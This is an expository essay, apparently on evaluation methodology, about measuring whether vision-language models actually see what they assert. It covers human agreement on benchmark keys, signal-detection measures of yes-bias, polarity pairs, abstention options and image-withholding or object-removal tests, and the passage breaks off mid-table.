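Consider the question of whether a man sitting at the kitchen table is a bachelor. If a model answers yes 90% of the time after a note that he lives alone and 10% of the time after a note about his wife, the effect is 0.8², or 0.64. If it answers yes 50% of the time after either note about a cup between red and orange, the effect is zero, although individual answers disagree half the time. The measure thus separates collateral information from vagueness. The same formula works for two different models, or for a model and a group of people, with p and p′ as their rates of answering yes. A large value could then also mean that they use the word "cup" differently.

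A low background effect is informative only if the claim has already passed the reversal test, in which changing the scene changes the verdict, because a model that says yes to everything also has a background effect of zero. A low value can also mean that the model is ignoring the notes, so the tester should include a claim like "He is a bachelor", on which the notes ought to have a large effect. The notes must count as context, not as part of the stimulus. If the modulus is long enough to include them, even "He is a bachelor" becomes observational, because everyone who has seen the same face and read the same note will agree.

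A note can also change how a model interprets the question. One of Quine's speakers can plainly see a rabbit's ears but says no to "Gavagai" because he thinks the linguist wants something to shoot and the rabbit is badly placed. Similarly, a model that has just read about a family's green cups might interpret "Is there a red cup?" as a question about what the family owns.

### Checking the answer key against people

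All this assumes that people who look at the picture agree about it, but benchmarks seldom give enough information to check whether they do. Kang and colleagues examined the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, only one gave a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues then collected human answers themselves. They took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks, 960 in all, and reduced each to the correct answer and one wrong one. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before the image or only after it. A hundred people took part online and 20 in a laboratory. Another 33 answered 192 of the questions with the original two to five options, which brought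 the total to 153 people and 35,136 trials. The online results for the two-option questions were:

| Viewing condition | Correct | Average share giving the commonest answer | Questions with unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, question after | 66.9% | 76.5% | 21.6% |
| 80 ms, question before | 68.7% | 78.0% | 24.2% |
| Own pace, question after | 75.8% | 81.9% | 34.6% |
| Own pace, question before | 81.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% |

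Each question had between four and nine answers per condition, usually six. Six people guessing at random would average about 66% in the third column, so the agreement after a brief glimpse is weaker than it looks. Agreement rises when people have time and know what to look for. Quine expects firm agreement only from well-placed observers, and someone who gets only an 80-millisecond glimpse is not well placed.

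Which models beat people also depended on the viewing condition. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse, and six beat those who read the question first and took their time.

For 518 of the 960 questions, at least 85% of the people in the best condition chose the key's answer. The key very probably reflects what people see in those cases, and a clear photograph of a red cup on a table should be one of them. The other 442 need a closer look, since low agreement does not always mean the key is wrong. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% on their sample, with participants who could not zoom in. V\* and two other benchmarks supplied 30% of the questions but 76% of the cases in which a strong model was right and most people were wrong. If people disagree about a cup, a tester should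 let them enlarge the picture before rewriting the key.

*HumanVQA* varies how people view the image but does not manipulate their background knowledge, so it tests whether observers agree without directly measuring the effect of that knowledge. Models could not have replaced the participants. When Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each condition, the models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, while people's changed by 14.

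### When the scene is only words

A text-only model cannot be shown the same image as other observers. The tester can describe the table, but there is a good argument that a description is a premise to reason from, not a stimulus. Quine says that people learn "red" mostly by having red things pointed out, and "bachelor" through its connections with other sentences. A text-only model has learned every word the second way. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, concludes that children's first words are tied to what they sense and a language model's words are not.

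Some philosophers reply that a model's words can still refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a student who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano still refers to Peano, because the name has a history that leads back to him, and a model trained on human text may inherit the same history. King is willing to grant this but thinks reference would not supply the missing link to the senses, because children respond to "red" and "water" before they can refer to objects.

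To get from the earlier description of a drinking vessel as "the colour of a ripe tomato" to "red", the model needs the standing sentence that ripe tomatoes are red. A note saying that the writer grows a variety that ripens yellow should therefore change the verdict on the description, but not the verdict on a photograph of the cup. The claim that the cup is red is the same in both cases, but it is less observational when the scene is described in those words.

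Carnap's robot suggests a reply, since it judges descriptions as well as objects. But Carnap's investigator first checks the words of a description against objects. A tester can do the same with a vision-language model. With a text-only model, the tester can only assume that the words have their usual human meaning. The tester can still measure the background effect, and a low value means that the model's verdict depends on little besides the description. People have to judge whether the description fits a visible scene.

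People seem to move easily between images and descriptions of them. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 matching captions. They found common dimensions behind both sets of judgments.

Most experiments on the sensory judgments of language models concern standing sentences, so they are less relevant here than they first appear. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of sensory stimuli were. The models' answers correlated with people's on all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral on which people arrange musical pitches. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied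 Knowledge* (2025) asked whether frying or steaming fish is usually louder, and which food is least likely to taste bitter. The answers to such questions don't depend on the occasion, and a model can learn them from what people have written. Orange, for example, is closer to red than to blue whatever objects are present.

Results are mixed even for general knowledge of this type. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which text-only models matched human ratings of words best on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement. Training on images does not reliably improve the match. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings for vision correlated with people's at 0.690, about as well as people's correlated with each other (0.696). GPT-4o, which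 had more multimodal training, reached only 0.439, though OpenAI has not published enough about its design to say why. Receiving the relevant signal is not enough either. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight speech models on whether spoken words sound round or sharp. The best reached barely half the human ceiling, and the models did not use the acoustic cues that people rely on.

Wang and colleagues come closer to an occasion sentence because they ask a text-only model, Qwen3-14B, about particular scenes. A small vision-language model wrote a caption for each image, and Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about the images from the captions alone. It scored 64.78%, and 67.14% when the prompt told it to imagine seeing the scene. The captions limit these scores. If a caption leaves out a red cup, imagining the scene cannot recover it, and the right answer to a question about the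 cup is neither yes nor no.

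## How to read a yes or a no

If a caption doesn't mention the red cup and the prompt asks about it but allows only "yes" or "no", a model will usually still pick one of the two words. Its answer is then little evidence of what is on the table. Even when the caption does settle the question, the tester has to work out whether "yes" expresses assent, which is a judgment that the claim is true.

What a "yes" means depends on how the question is worded. "Yes" to "Is there a red cup on the table?" affirms that there is one, and "yes" to "Is the table free of red cups?" denies it. "Yes" to "Isn't there a red cup on the table?" could mean either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) warns about this ambiguity in negative questions, which are best avoided. Some replies contain neither "yes" nor "no", and *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li,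 Du and colleagues, 2023) notes that a program that looks only for those words can misclassify such replies.

The larger difficulty is response bias, a tendency towards one answer whatever the scene shows. Survey researchers call a human form of it acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire states. A biased model may distinguish tables with cups from tables without them quite well and still answer yes on very little evidence.

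### Separating bias from sensitivity

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a model distinguishes photographs with a red cup from those without one, and how readily it says yes. It assumes that every photograph supplies some amount of evidence for a red cup, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve across photographs without a cup, and the same curve shifted to the right across photographs with one. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the model's *sensitivity*, d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is its *criterion*, c. A negative c means the model says yes on weak evidence, and a positive c means it needs strong evidence.

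The tester can't observe the curves, but can count two things. The hit rate H is the share of photographs with a cup that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of photographs without a cup that get one. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. With the midpoint at zero, the assumptions above give

z(H) = d′/2 − c

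z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first, and then adding the two, gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose Model A says yes to 90% of the photographs with a cup and 40% of those without. Model B says yes to 75% and 25%. If half the photographs contain a cup, both models are right 75% of the time. Model A has a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about −0.51, while Model B has a d′ of about 1.35 and a c of 0. Model A distinguishes the two kinds of photograph slightly better but loses that advantage by saying yes too readily. With its threshold at the midpoint (c = 0), it would be right about 78% of the time.

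*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from a benchmark on when a model should call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples.

The theory is useful only if bias can change while sensitivity stays the same, and this seems to be roughly true of language models. Dong and colleagues made copies of four models, pushed the copies' internal activity towards yes, and trained the original models to imitate them. The criterion moved and sensitivity did not change significantly, although the measurements for two of the models were too imprecise to rule out a modest change. *Represented but misread* (2026) also found that attempts to shift the bias acted mainly on the criterion. It adds that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt,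 so a tester who reports c should also report the exact prompt.

A hit rate or false-alarm rate of 0% or 100% gives no finite d′, because z is infinite at those values. The usual correction adds half a yes to each count and one photograph to each total. A model that makes no mistakes then gets a d′ of about 4.3 on 30 photographs with a cup and 30 without, but about 5.9 on 300 of each, only because there are more photographs. Near-perfect hit rates also make d′ hard to interpret. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which every model had a hit rate close to 100%, so differences in d′ reflected only the false alarms and could not separate sensitivity from bias. The remedy is to add harder scenes, such as ones with smaller or partly hidden cups.

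### Which way models lean

In 2023 Li and colleagues built POPE, a test that many later papers use. For each of 500 photographs, they asked "Is there a … in the image?" about three objects that were in it and three that were not. They picked the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear beside the ones in the picture. Three of the five models they tested answered yes to at least 95% of the questions.

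Li and colleagues report accuracy and related scores, which are enough to calculate d′ and c. The table shows both values for two of the models, calculated without the correction for extreme rates.

| Model and absent objects | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, random | 99.8% | 90.9% | 54.4% | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 93.9% | 16.5% | 88.7% | 2.52 | −0.29 |
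| InstructBLIP, often seen with the visible objects | 93.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 1.64 | −0.68 |

LLaVA's accuracy is close to chance, yet its d′ matches Model A's. The pictures did affect its answers, since it answered no for 9% of the absent objects and only 0.2% of the present ones. But a few answers can change this d′ considerably. The 0.2% is three misses in 1,500 questions, and with only one miss d′ would have been about 1.9.

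InstructBLIP detected the present objects equally well in both conditions but produced far more false alarms when the absent objects were plausible. Both d′ and c therefore depend on which scenes without a cup the tester chooses, since a breakfast table with a saucer on it is a much harder test than a beach.

The lean towards yes persisted in somewhat later models. Chan and colleagues measured yes-rates above 90% for LLaVA-1.5 on three benchmarks where the right answer was yes about half the time. *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two similar photographs with two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model that always answers yes gets half the individual answers right but never answers a question correctly for both photographs. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 got 69% of individual answers right. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered a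 question correctly for both photographs about 47% of the time, but it did so only 40% of the time. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the comparison, got 86% of individual answers right and answered 73% of questions correctly for both photographs, close to the 74% expected if its errors were independent. The habit of repeating an answer therefore seems to have weakened, although differences in difficulty between questions could hide part of it.

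Training can reverse a model's bias toward "yes". Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, trained vision-language models to prefer correct replies over nearly identical ones containing an error. On *NaturalBench*, the models had said "yes" too often before this training, but tended to say "no" more often than "yes" afterwards. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning. These may have contributed, since the share of four-question sets that the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered entirely correctly rose from 14.9% to 18.2%. But "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, so saying "no" more often is also a bias.

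Bias also varies with difficulty. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 18 open models two photographs side by side and asked whether they showed the same individual animal. Seventeen models were biased towards yes, and their bias grew as the pairs got harder. In the hardest condition, different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different. Seventeen models had a negative d′ in this condition, meaning that they said "same" more often for different animals than for the same one. Guessing would give a d′ near zero, so these models were using the pictures, but they relied on overall resemblance, which was misleading here.

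### Asking the question both ways round

The lean in the animal test has two possible sources. The models may favour the word "yes", or they may be too ready to judge two animals the same. To tell these apart, a tester can ask a second question for which "yes" means the opposite. This makes a *polarity pair*. For a table that does have a red cup on it, the possible pairs of answers are:

| "Is there a red cup on the table?" | "Is the table free of red cups?" | Result |
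|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistent and right |
| No | Yes | Consistent and wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory, leaning towards yes |
| No | No | Contradictory, leaning towards no |

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model's errors are consistent or contradictory. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of answers, one model gets 60 pairs right and 40 consistently wrong, while another gets 20 right and answers yes to both questions in the other 80. Both have 60% of their individual answers right, but only the first gives a clear verdict on every table. Paired accuracy, which Chan and colleagues use, counts only the right pairs. It separates these two models, but it would give 20% both to a model with 80 contradictory pairs and to one with 80 consistently wrong pairs. Reporting the right, consistently wrong and contradictory pairs separately avoids this. For comparison, coin-flipping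 would produce on average a quarter right pairs, a quarter consistently wrong and half contradictory.

Polarity pairs can also split the criterion into a threshold on the evidence, t, and a preference for the word "no", b. Dong and colleagues described physical situations in words, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a certain tool would be wise, then whether it would be a mistake. The criterion is t + b for the direct question and t − b for the reversed question when it is scored by meaning. Half the sum of the two criteria gives t, and half the difference gives b. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, nearly all of the apparent caution was a preference for "no". The other 12 stayed cautious after this correction.

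The same reasoning helps interpret Braun's study of acquiescence. Braun gave five models (three open models of different sizes from Meta and Mistral, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o) nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in five wordings. The neutral one offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree …?" and "Do you disagree …?" One would expect people to say yes more often when a question invites agreement. On the English tasks, however, changing the neutral question to a plain yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option, such as "Void", by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German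 and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern.

Braun's own counts make a general preference for "no" doubtful. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposites, so a consistent model should answer yes to exactly one of them for each text, or 50% overall. In English the four open models answered yes to between 60% and 65%, and GPT-4o to 49%. Gemma must have answered yes to both questions for at least 952 of the 3,394 texts. Braun also compares how often models answered "no" to the disagreement question with how often they chose the second option, although that "no" endorses the first. The rise in "no" answers to the agreement question may instead come from the neutral wording, which always listed the options in the same order and may have favoured the first. The study shows that wording changes the answers a great deal, but it doesn't establish a general preference for "no". It also tested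 legal clauses, which are very different from claims about cups.

### Open questions and lists of options

The answer format can also affect whether a model is right. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models open questions about photographs and kept those that the models answered correctly. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each question in yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. For example, "What colour is the cup?" could become "Is the cup red?" or the same question with four colours to choose from. They counted a model as inconsistent if it got either of the new versions wrong. On GQA, a collection of questions about everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V were each inconsistent more than 15% of the time. On SeedBench, another benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL's rate was as high as 38% on some tasks. Inconsistency was most common on questions about counting and spatial relations.

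These rates probably overstate the effect of format. A model that got the open question right by luck can only do as well or worse on the rewritten questions, and two of them give it two chances to fail. Some rewrites were also faulty. People who checked samples judged 96.5% of the conversions from open to yes-or-no questions correct, and 94.8% of those to multiple-choice. If the faults were independent, about 9% of questions would have at least one bad version.

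Fan and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. For open questions, 19% of Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image went to the relevant object, compared with about 12% for yes-or-no questions. To test whether this shift caused the errors, they raised the attention on the object back towards its level for open questions. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose by 2.0 points on V\*, a benchmark of small details, and multiple-choice accuracy rose by 2.9. On GQA the gain was about 1.3 points. Attention therefore seems to be a cause of the inconsistency, but the gains are too small to show that it is the main one.

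Chan and colleagues found a different cause, also in attention. In the last layers of LLaVA-1.5, much of the attention goes to uninformative tokens that come before the image. Moving that attention to the image and the question reduced the yes-bias. On most of their benchmarks, moving it to the question alone worked better than moving it to the image alone.

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan and colleagues trained eight artificial tokens to restore the attention pattern of open questions and inserted them into the prompt as a remedy. Inconsistency on GQA generally fell, and Qwen2.5-VL's score on V\* rose from 67.0% to 69.5%, but its score on HallusionBench, a test for invented content, fell from 71.5% to 68.8%. A tester who wants to know what a deployed model asserts should ask in more than one format rather than add these tokens, which change the system under test.

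Open questions have a weakness too, because a model can recognise something it fails to name. Rayeed and colleagues asked models for the common names of organisms in photographs. The models gave the exact name 3.9% of the time without options and chose it 64.5% of the time from four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The gap should be far smaller for a cup, which most people can name, but a description that doesn't mention a cup is still weak evidence that the model disagrees that one is there.

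Yes-or-no answers and captions can agree well about cups and similar objects. Li and colleagues compared them in two models that did not answer yes to nearly everything. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445, five of which appeared in its captions.

### When the model doesn't decide

Models almost never abstain when forced to choose. Braun told the models to answer with just "yes" or "no", and only 369 of 152,788 replies failed to begin with one of them. A forced "yes" about a cup behind a jug looks the same as a "yes" about a cup in plain view. Repeating the question doesn't always reveal the difference, because a model can keep making the same forced choice, as happened with most of Agate's ambiguous drawings.

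*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats the readiness to assert something under uncertainty as a matter of criterion. Offering "can't tell" gives the model room for two criteria, one for saying yes and one for saying no. Suppose a model's answers are:

| Scenes | Yes | Can't tell | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a red cup | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Without a red cup | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Comparing "yes" with everything else gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which puts the criterion at 0.22. Comparing "yes or can't tell" with "no" gives rates of 92% and 30%, which puts it at −0.44. The model abstains when the evidence lies between these two criteria. The values of d′ are similar, 2.12 and 1.93, as they should be if the same evidence underlies both comparisons. Dropping the abstentions before calculating would remove many of the hard scenes and make the model look more sensitive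 than it is.

The "can't tell" option should be worded the same way for every scene, including a few where the right answer is obvious. If the model answers "can't tell" about a cup in full view, the prompt is causing it to hedge. If it never gives that answer about a completely hidden cup, the option isn't working.

"Can't tell" may mean that the model cannot see enough, that it sees enough but finds the case borderline, or that it is refusing to answer. The tester can offer these as separate replies, but the model may misreport its reason, so changing the scene is a better check. If the jug is hiding the cup, moving it should produce a yes or a no. If the cup is a borderline orange-red, changing its colour should do the same. A refusal depends on the topic, so it should persist however clear the picture is. A model might decline to name the man at the table, for example, but readily describe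 the cup in his hand. The tester should count refusals separately, because they are evidence of what the model is willing to discuss, not of what it sees.

### The word or its probability

With many open models, the tester can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of sampling a word. This reveals differences that a sampled answer can miss. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for a photograph with the cup and 70% for one without it, the model will usually say yes to both, but its probabilities still rank the two photographs correctly.

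*NaturalBench* shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Its "debiased" score sets the threshold separately for each question, so that the model must give different answers for the two photographs. With this change, the share of questions answered correctly for both photographs rose from 39% to 86% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 65% to 94% for GPT-4o. Part of the rise is automatic, because random guessing gets both right half the time when the answers must differ, compared with a quarter of the time otherwise. The method also requires knowing in advance that the right answers differ. The debiased score measures whether the model can distinguish the scenes, while the ordinary score is closer to what the model would assert to a user.

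The probabilities can't be read directly as degrees of confidence. *Represented but misread* compared the log-odds of answers from base and post-trained models, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. A change of 0.53 multiplies the odds by 1.7, and a change of 2.89 multiplies them by 18. A post-trained model that gives "yes" 99% may therefore have no better evidence than a base model that gives it 70%. Within one model and one prompt, the ranking of scenes is more informative than the probabilities themselves.

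Sampling replies works with any model and includes the effect of any reasoning before the answer. If a model reasons first, the probability of "yes" at the end mostly reflects that one chain of reasoning, so the tester still has to repeat the whole run. The probability of "yes" also leaves out affirmative replies that begin with "There is" or "I can see", unless the tester adds their probabilities to it. Sampled replies are therefore the better main measure of what a model asserts, and probabilities can supplement them where the model provides them.

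### A minimal question set

For the claim that there is a red cup on the table, four prompts cover the main problems. The tester needs two photographs of the same table, one with the cup and one without.

| Prompt | With the cup | Without the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a red cup on the table? Answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". | Yes | No |
| Is the table free of red cups? Answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". | No | Yes |
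| Which is correct: "red cup on the table", "no red cup on the table" or "can't tell"? | Red cup | No red cup |
| What objects are on the table, and what colour is each? | Mentions a red cup | Mentions no red cup |

The third prompt does not use the words "yes" and "no", and half its runs should list the first two options in the opposite order. A third photograph, with the cup completely hidden, tests whether the model will abstain. Each prompt is run with each photograph in ten new conversations, for a total of 120 conversations.

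The model assents to the claim about the first photograph if its answers to the first three prompts, scored by meaning, agree with each other and reverse when the cup is gone. If its answer to the fourth prompt doesn't mention the cup, the tester can ask what else is on the table before treating the omission as a conflict. Ten runs on one photograph measure only the randomness of the replies, so to estimate d′ and c, the tester needs to run the same prompts on photographs of several dozen different tables.

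## Changes to the scene that should change the answer

Besides taking the cup off the table, a tester can apply Quine's reversal test by altering one property of the cup, putting it in an unexpected place, or withholding the photograph. If the answer stays the same when the relevant feature changes, it was not about that feature.

Different changes to the scene expose different failings. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer "Is there a red cup on the table?" One answers from what is visible, one guesses from what similar scenes usually contain, and one always says yes.

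| Scene | Sees | Guesses from typical scenes | Always says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen table with a red cup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same table, cup removed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same table, cup recoloured green | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same table, cup replaced by a hammer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operating table with a red cup on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operating table with no cup | No | No | Yes |
| Plain grey image | Can't tell | Whatever is usual for tables | Yes |

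Suppose three models are asked whether there is a red cup on the table. The first answers from what the photograph shows, the second guesses from the setting that a kitchen table has a cup, and the third always answers yes. All three are right on ordinary photographs of kitchen tables with red cups. Removing the cup makes both the second and third models wrong. A photograph of an operating table tells those two apart, because the second answers no and the third still answers yes. Real models mix these behaviors, so the tester has to compare rates over many scenes. For example, a model that answers from the image in 60% of kitchen photographs and guesses from the setting in the rest would answer yes for every kitchen table with a cup and for 40% of those without one.

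### Withholding the image

The crudest change is to send the question with no image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the reply with the image as M(x, q) and the reply without it as M(∅, q), where x is the image and q is the question. Comparing them is necessary because a reply can look exactly the same whether or not the model used the image.

*MIRAGE* reports that models asked 200 questions about nonexistent images confidently described visual details in over 60% of their replies, on average. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Guessing explains part of this. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option academic questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the images and 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy, while random guessing would have kept 33%. The rest must come from clues in the questions and from what the model learned in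 training. When a tester told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so testing this way will underestimate how much a model can answer without an image.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, got a very different result. When they withheld the images from six small open models, accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. They did not run this test on commercial models, but much of the difference is probably due to their questions, which had no fixed list of options and so were much harder to answer correctly by guessing.

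Their main experiment kept the image fixed and varied how much the question drew on existing text. For each of 540 images from 21 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions:

- one from the benchmark's original question and answer
- one from a batch of simpler questions about details of the image
- one from the original question and further simple questions, produced one at a time in a conversation
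- one from the image alone.

All 11 models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B, which did best, fell from 69.3% to 42.0%. The new questions were harder, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the new reference answers. The drop does not show that the models had answered the original questions from text, because without the image the six open models got only 5–9% of those right.

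Singla and colleagues raised the scores with worked examples and with reinforcement learning. The examples added 8 to 18.5 points on average when they matched the way the question had been written. However, they were simpler questions about the image with their correct answers, so the models may have taken part of the solution from the text. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded Qwen3.5-4B for correct and properly formatted answers, added 17 to 27 points on held-out images and 8 to 17.5 points on questions from new sources. Some of that gain may come from better formatting. To show that the trained model relies less on text, a tester would have to withhold the images again and check whether its score drops more than it did before training.

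Blanking an image, removing it and replacing it with a different scene can give different results. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models chose actions from pictures of a road. SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 10% when there was no image. MiniCPM-V 4.5 changed its action on every frame when the image was blank, but on only 1.4% when the image showed a different scene. Two roads can call for the same action, so keeping the same action need not be an error. But a tester who used only blank images would have concluded that MiniCPM-V 4.5's actions depended closely on the road shown.

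The same experiment shows why a tester should first repeat the unchanged image. Kimi K3 chose a different action 79% of the time when it received the identical picture again, the same rate as when it received a different scene. The 79% rate for different scenes is therefore not evidence that its choices depended strongly on the picture.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that ordinary training barely discourages models from answering without using the image. If the question alone predicts the answer nearly as well as the question and image together, a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, and people mostly ask about things that are visible. When the image is missing, the model in effect fills in a likely one, which for a question about a red cup may well contain a red cup.

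### Removing the object

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) came closest to the red cup test in *Seeing without Looking*. They took photographs from POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, and kept those that contained the object in question. They located the object with software, then blacked out its exact shape, blacked out a rectangle around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

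| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

The "outline" column is weak evidence of guessing, because a cup-shaped black patch still looks like a cup. A black rectangle hides the shape, but a cup could still be behind it. Replacing the object avoids both problems. The right answer was then no, unless the photograph contained another object of the same kind that the software missed, but the models still said yes 27% to 63% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B's yes-rate fell by 61 points, so many of its answers did depend on the object.

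After each edit, the log-probability of "yes" fell relative to that of "no", but "yes" often remained more likely. The gap was still larger than with no image, which suggests that the rest of the scene was supporting the answer.

Lan and colleagues also offered "unknown" as an answer. With no image, six of seven models almost never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. But two of the six, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, were able to use the option, since they chose it for about 80% of images that were three-quarters random noise.

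### One wrong detail in a familiar picture

Changing one detail of a familiar subject tests whether a model answers from memory or from the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to a puma, and made similar changes to flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures, and 2% on animals with an extra leg. About 76% of their answers on the altered pictures matched the familiar version. Repeating the experiment five times changed the average by less than a percentage point, so chance does not explain the errors.

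Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the original pictures and 25% of the altered ones. A model that always said yes would score 100% and 0%, so a bias toward yes could partly explain this result. The counting questions don't have this problem.

The failure persists in newer models. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. Choosing from four options, the models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. When 25 people saw each picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures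 and 97.5% of the altered ones, though using the majority answer hides individual mistakes.

Poor counting explains only a small part of the models' errors. Miscounting should have produced a wide spread of wrong answers, but 77% of them gave the usual number. Models gave the usual number more often when a part had been removed (64–67% of pictures) than when one had been added (22–36%). A red cup test should therefore include scenes where a cup has been removed from a place where one belongs, as well as scenes where one has been added.

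Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation must have come from the picture rather than just the question's wording. The models seem to have recognised the parrot without looking closely enough to count its parts. Blurring everything except the relevant parts raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. So did warning the model that some images were altered and telling it to count only what it saw.

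Most of these tests ran with the models' reasoning mode off. Turning it on in four models added only 3.8 points. One reason may be that a model can write "let me look again" without doing so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests this by swapping the picture partway through the reasoning and prompting the model to re-examine it. If the model does look again, its answer should fit the new picture.

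### Famous illusions with the trick undone

Optical illusions are useful because a model may have learned the correct answer along with the picture. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one line's arrowheads point outwards and the other's point inwards. A model that answers "equal" may have compared the lines or recognised the illusion.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from 27 illusions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*: 11 about size, seven about colour or brightness, and nine about orientation. They altered each illusion at ten strengths so that the right answer reversed, for example by making one line actually longer. For comparison, they made versions of the original and altered images without the misleading elements, such as the arrowheads. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family.

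Each model answered a polarity pair, two opposite questions, about each image, such as whether the lines were the same length and whether they were different. Sun and colleagues call the share of pairs given opposite answers *polarity-flip consistency*, whether or not those answers were right. GPT-5 scored 92%, with 61% of pairs right and 31% consistently wrong, and contradicted itself on the other 8%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B contradicted itself on 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so its other answers are hard to interpret.

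The next table gives the percentage of pairs that were entirely right for six of the models.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Plain, original | Plain, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
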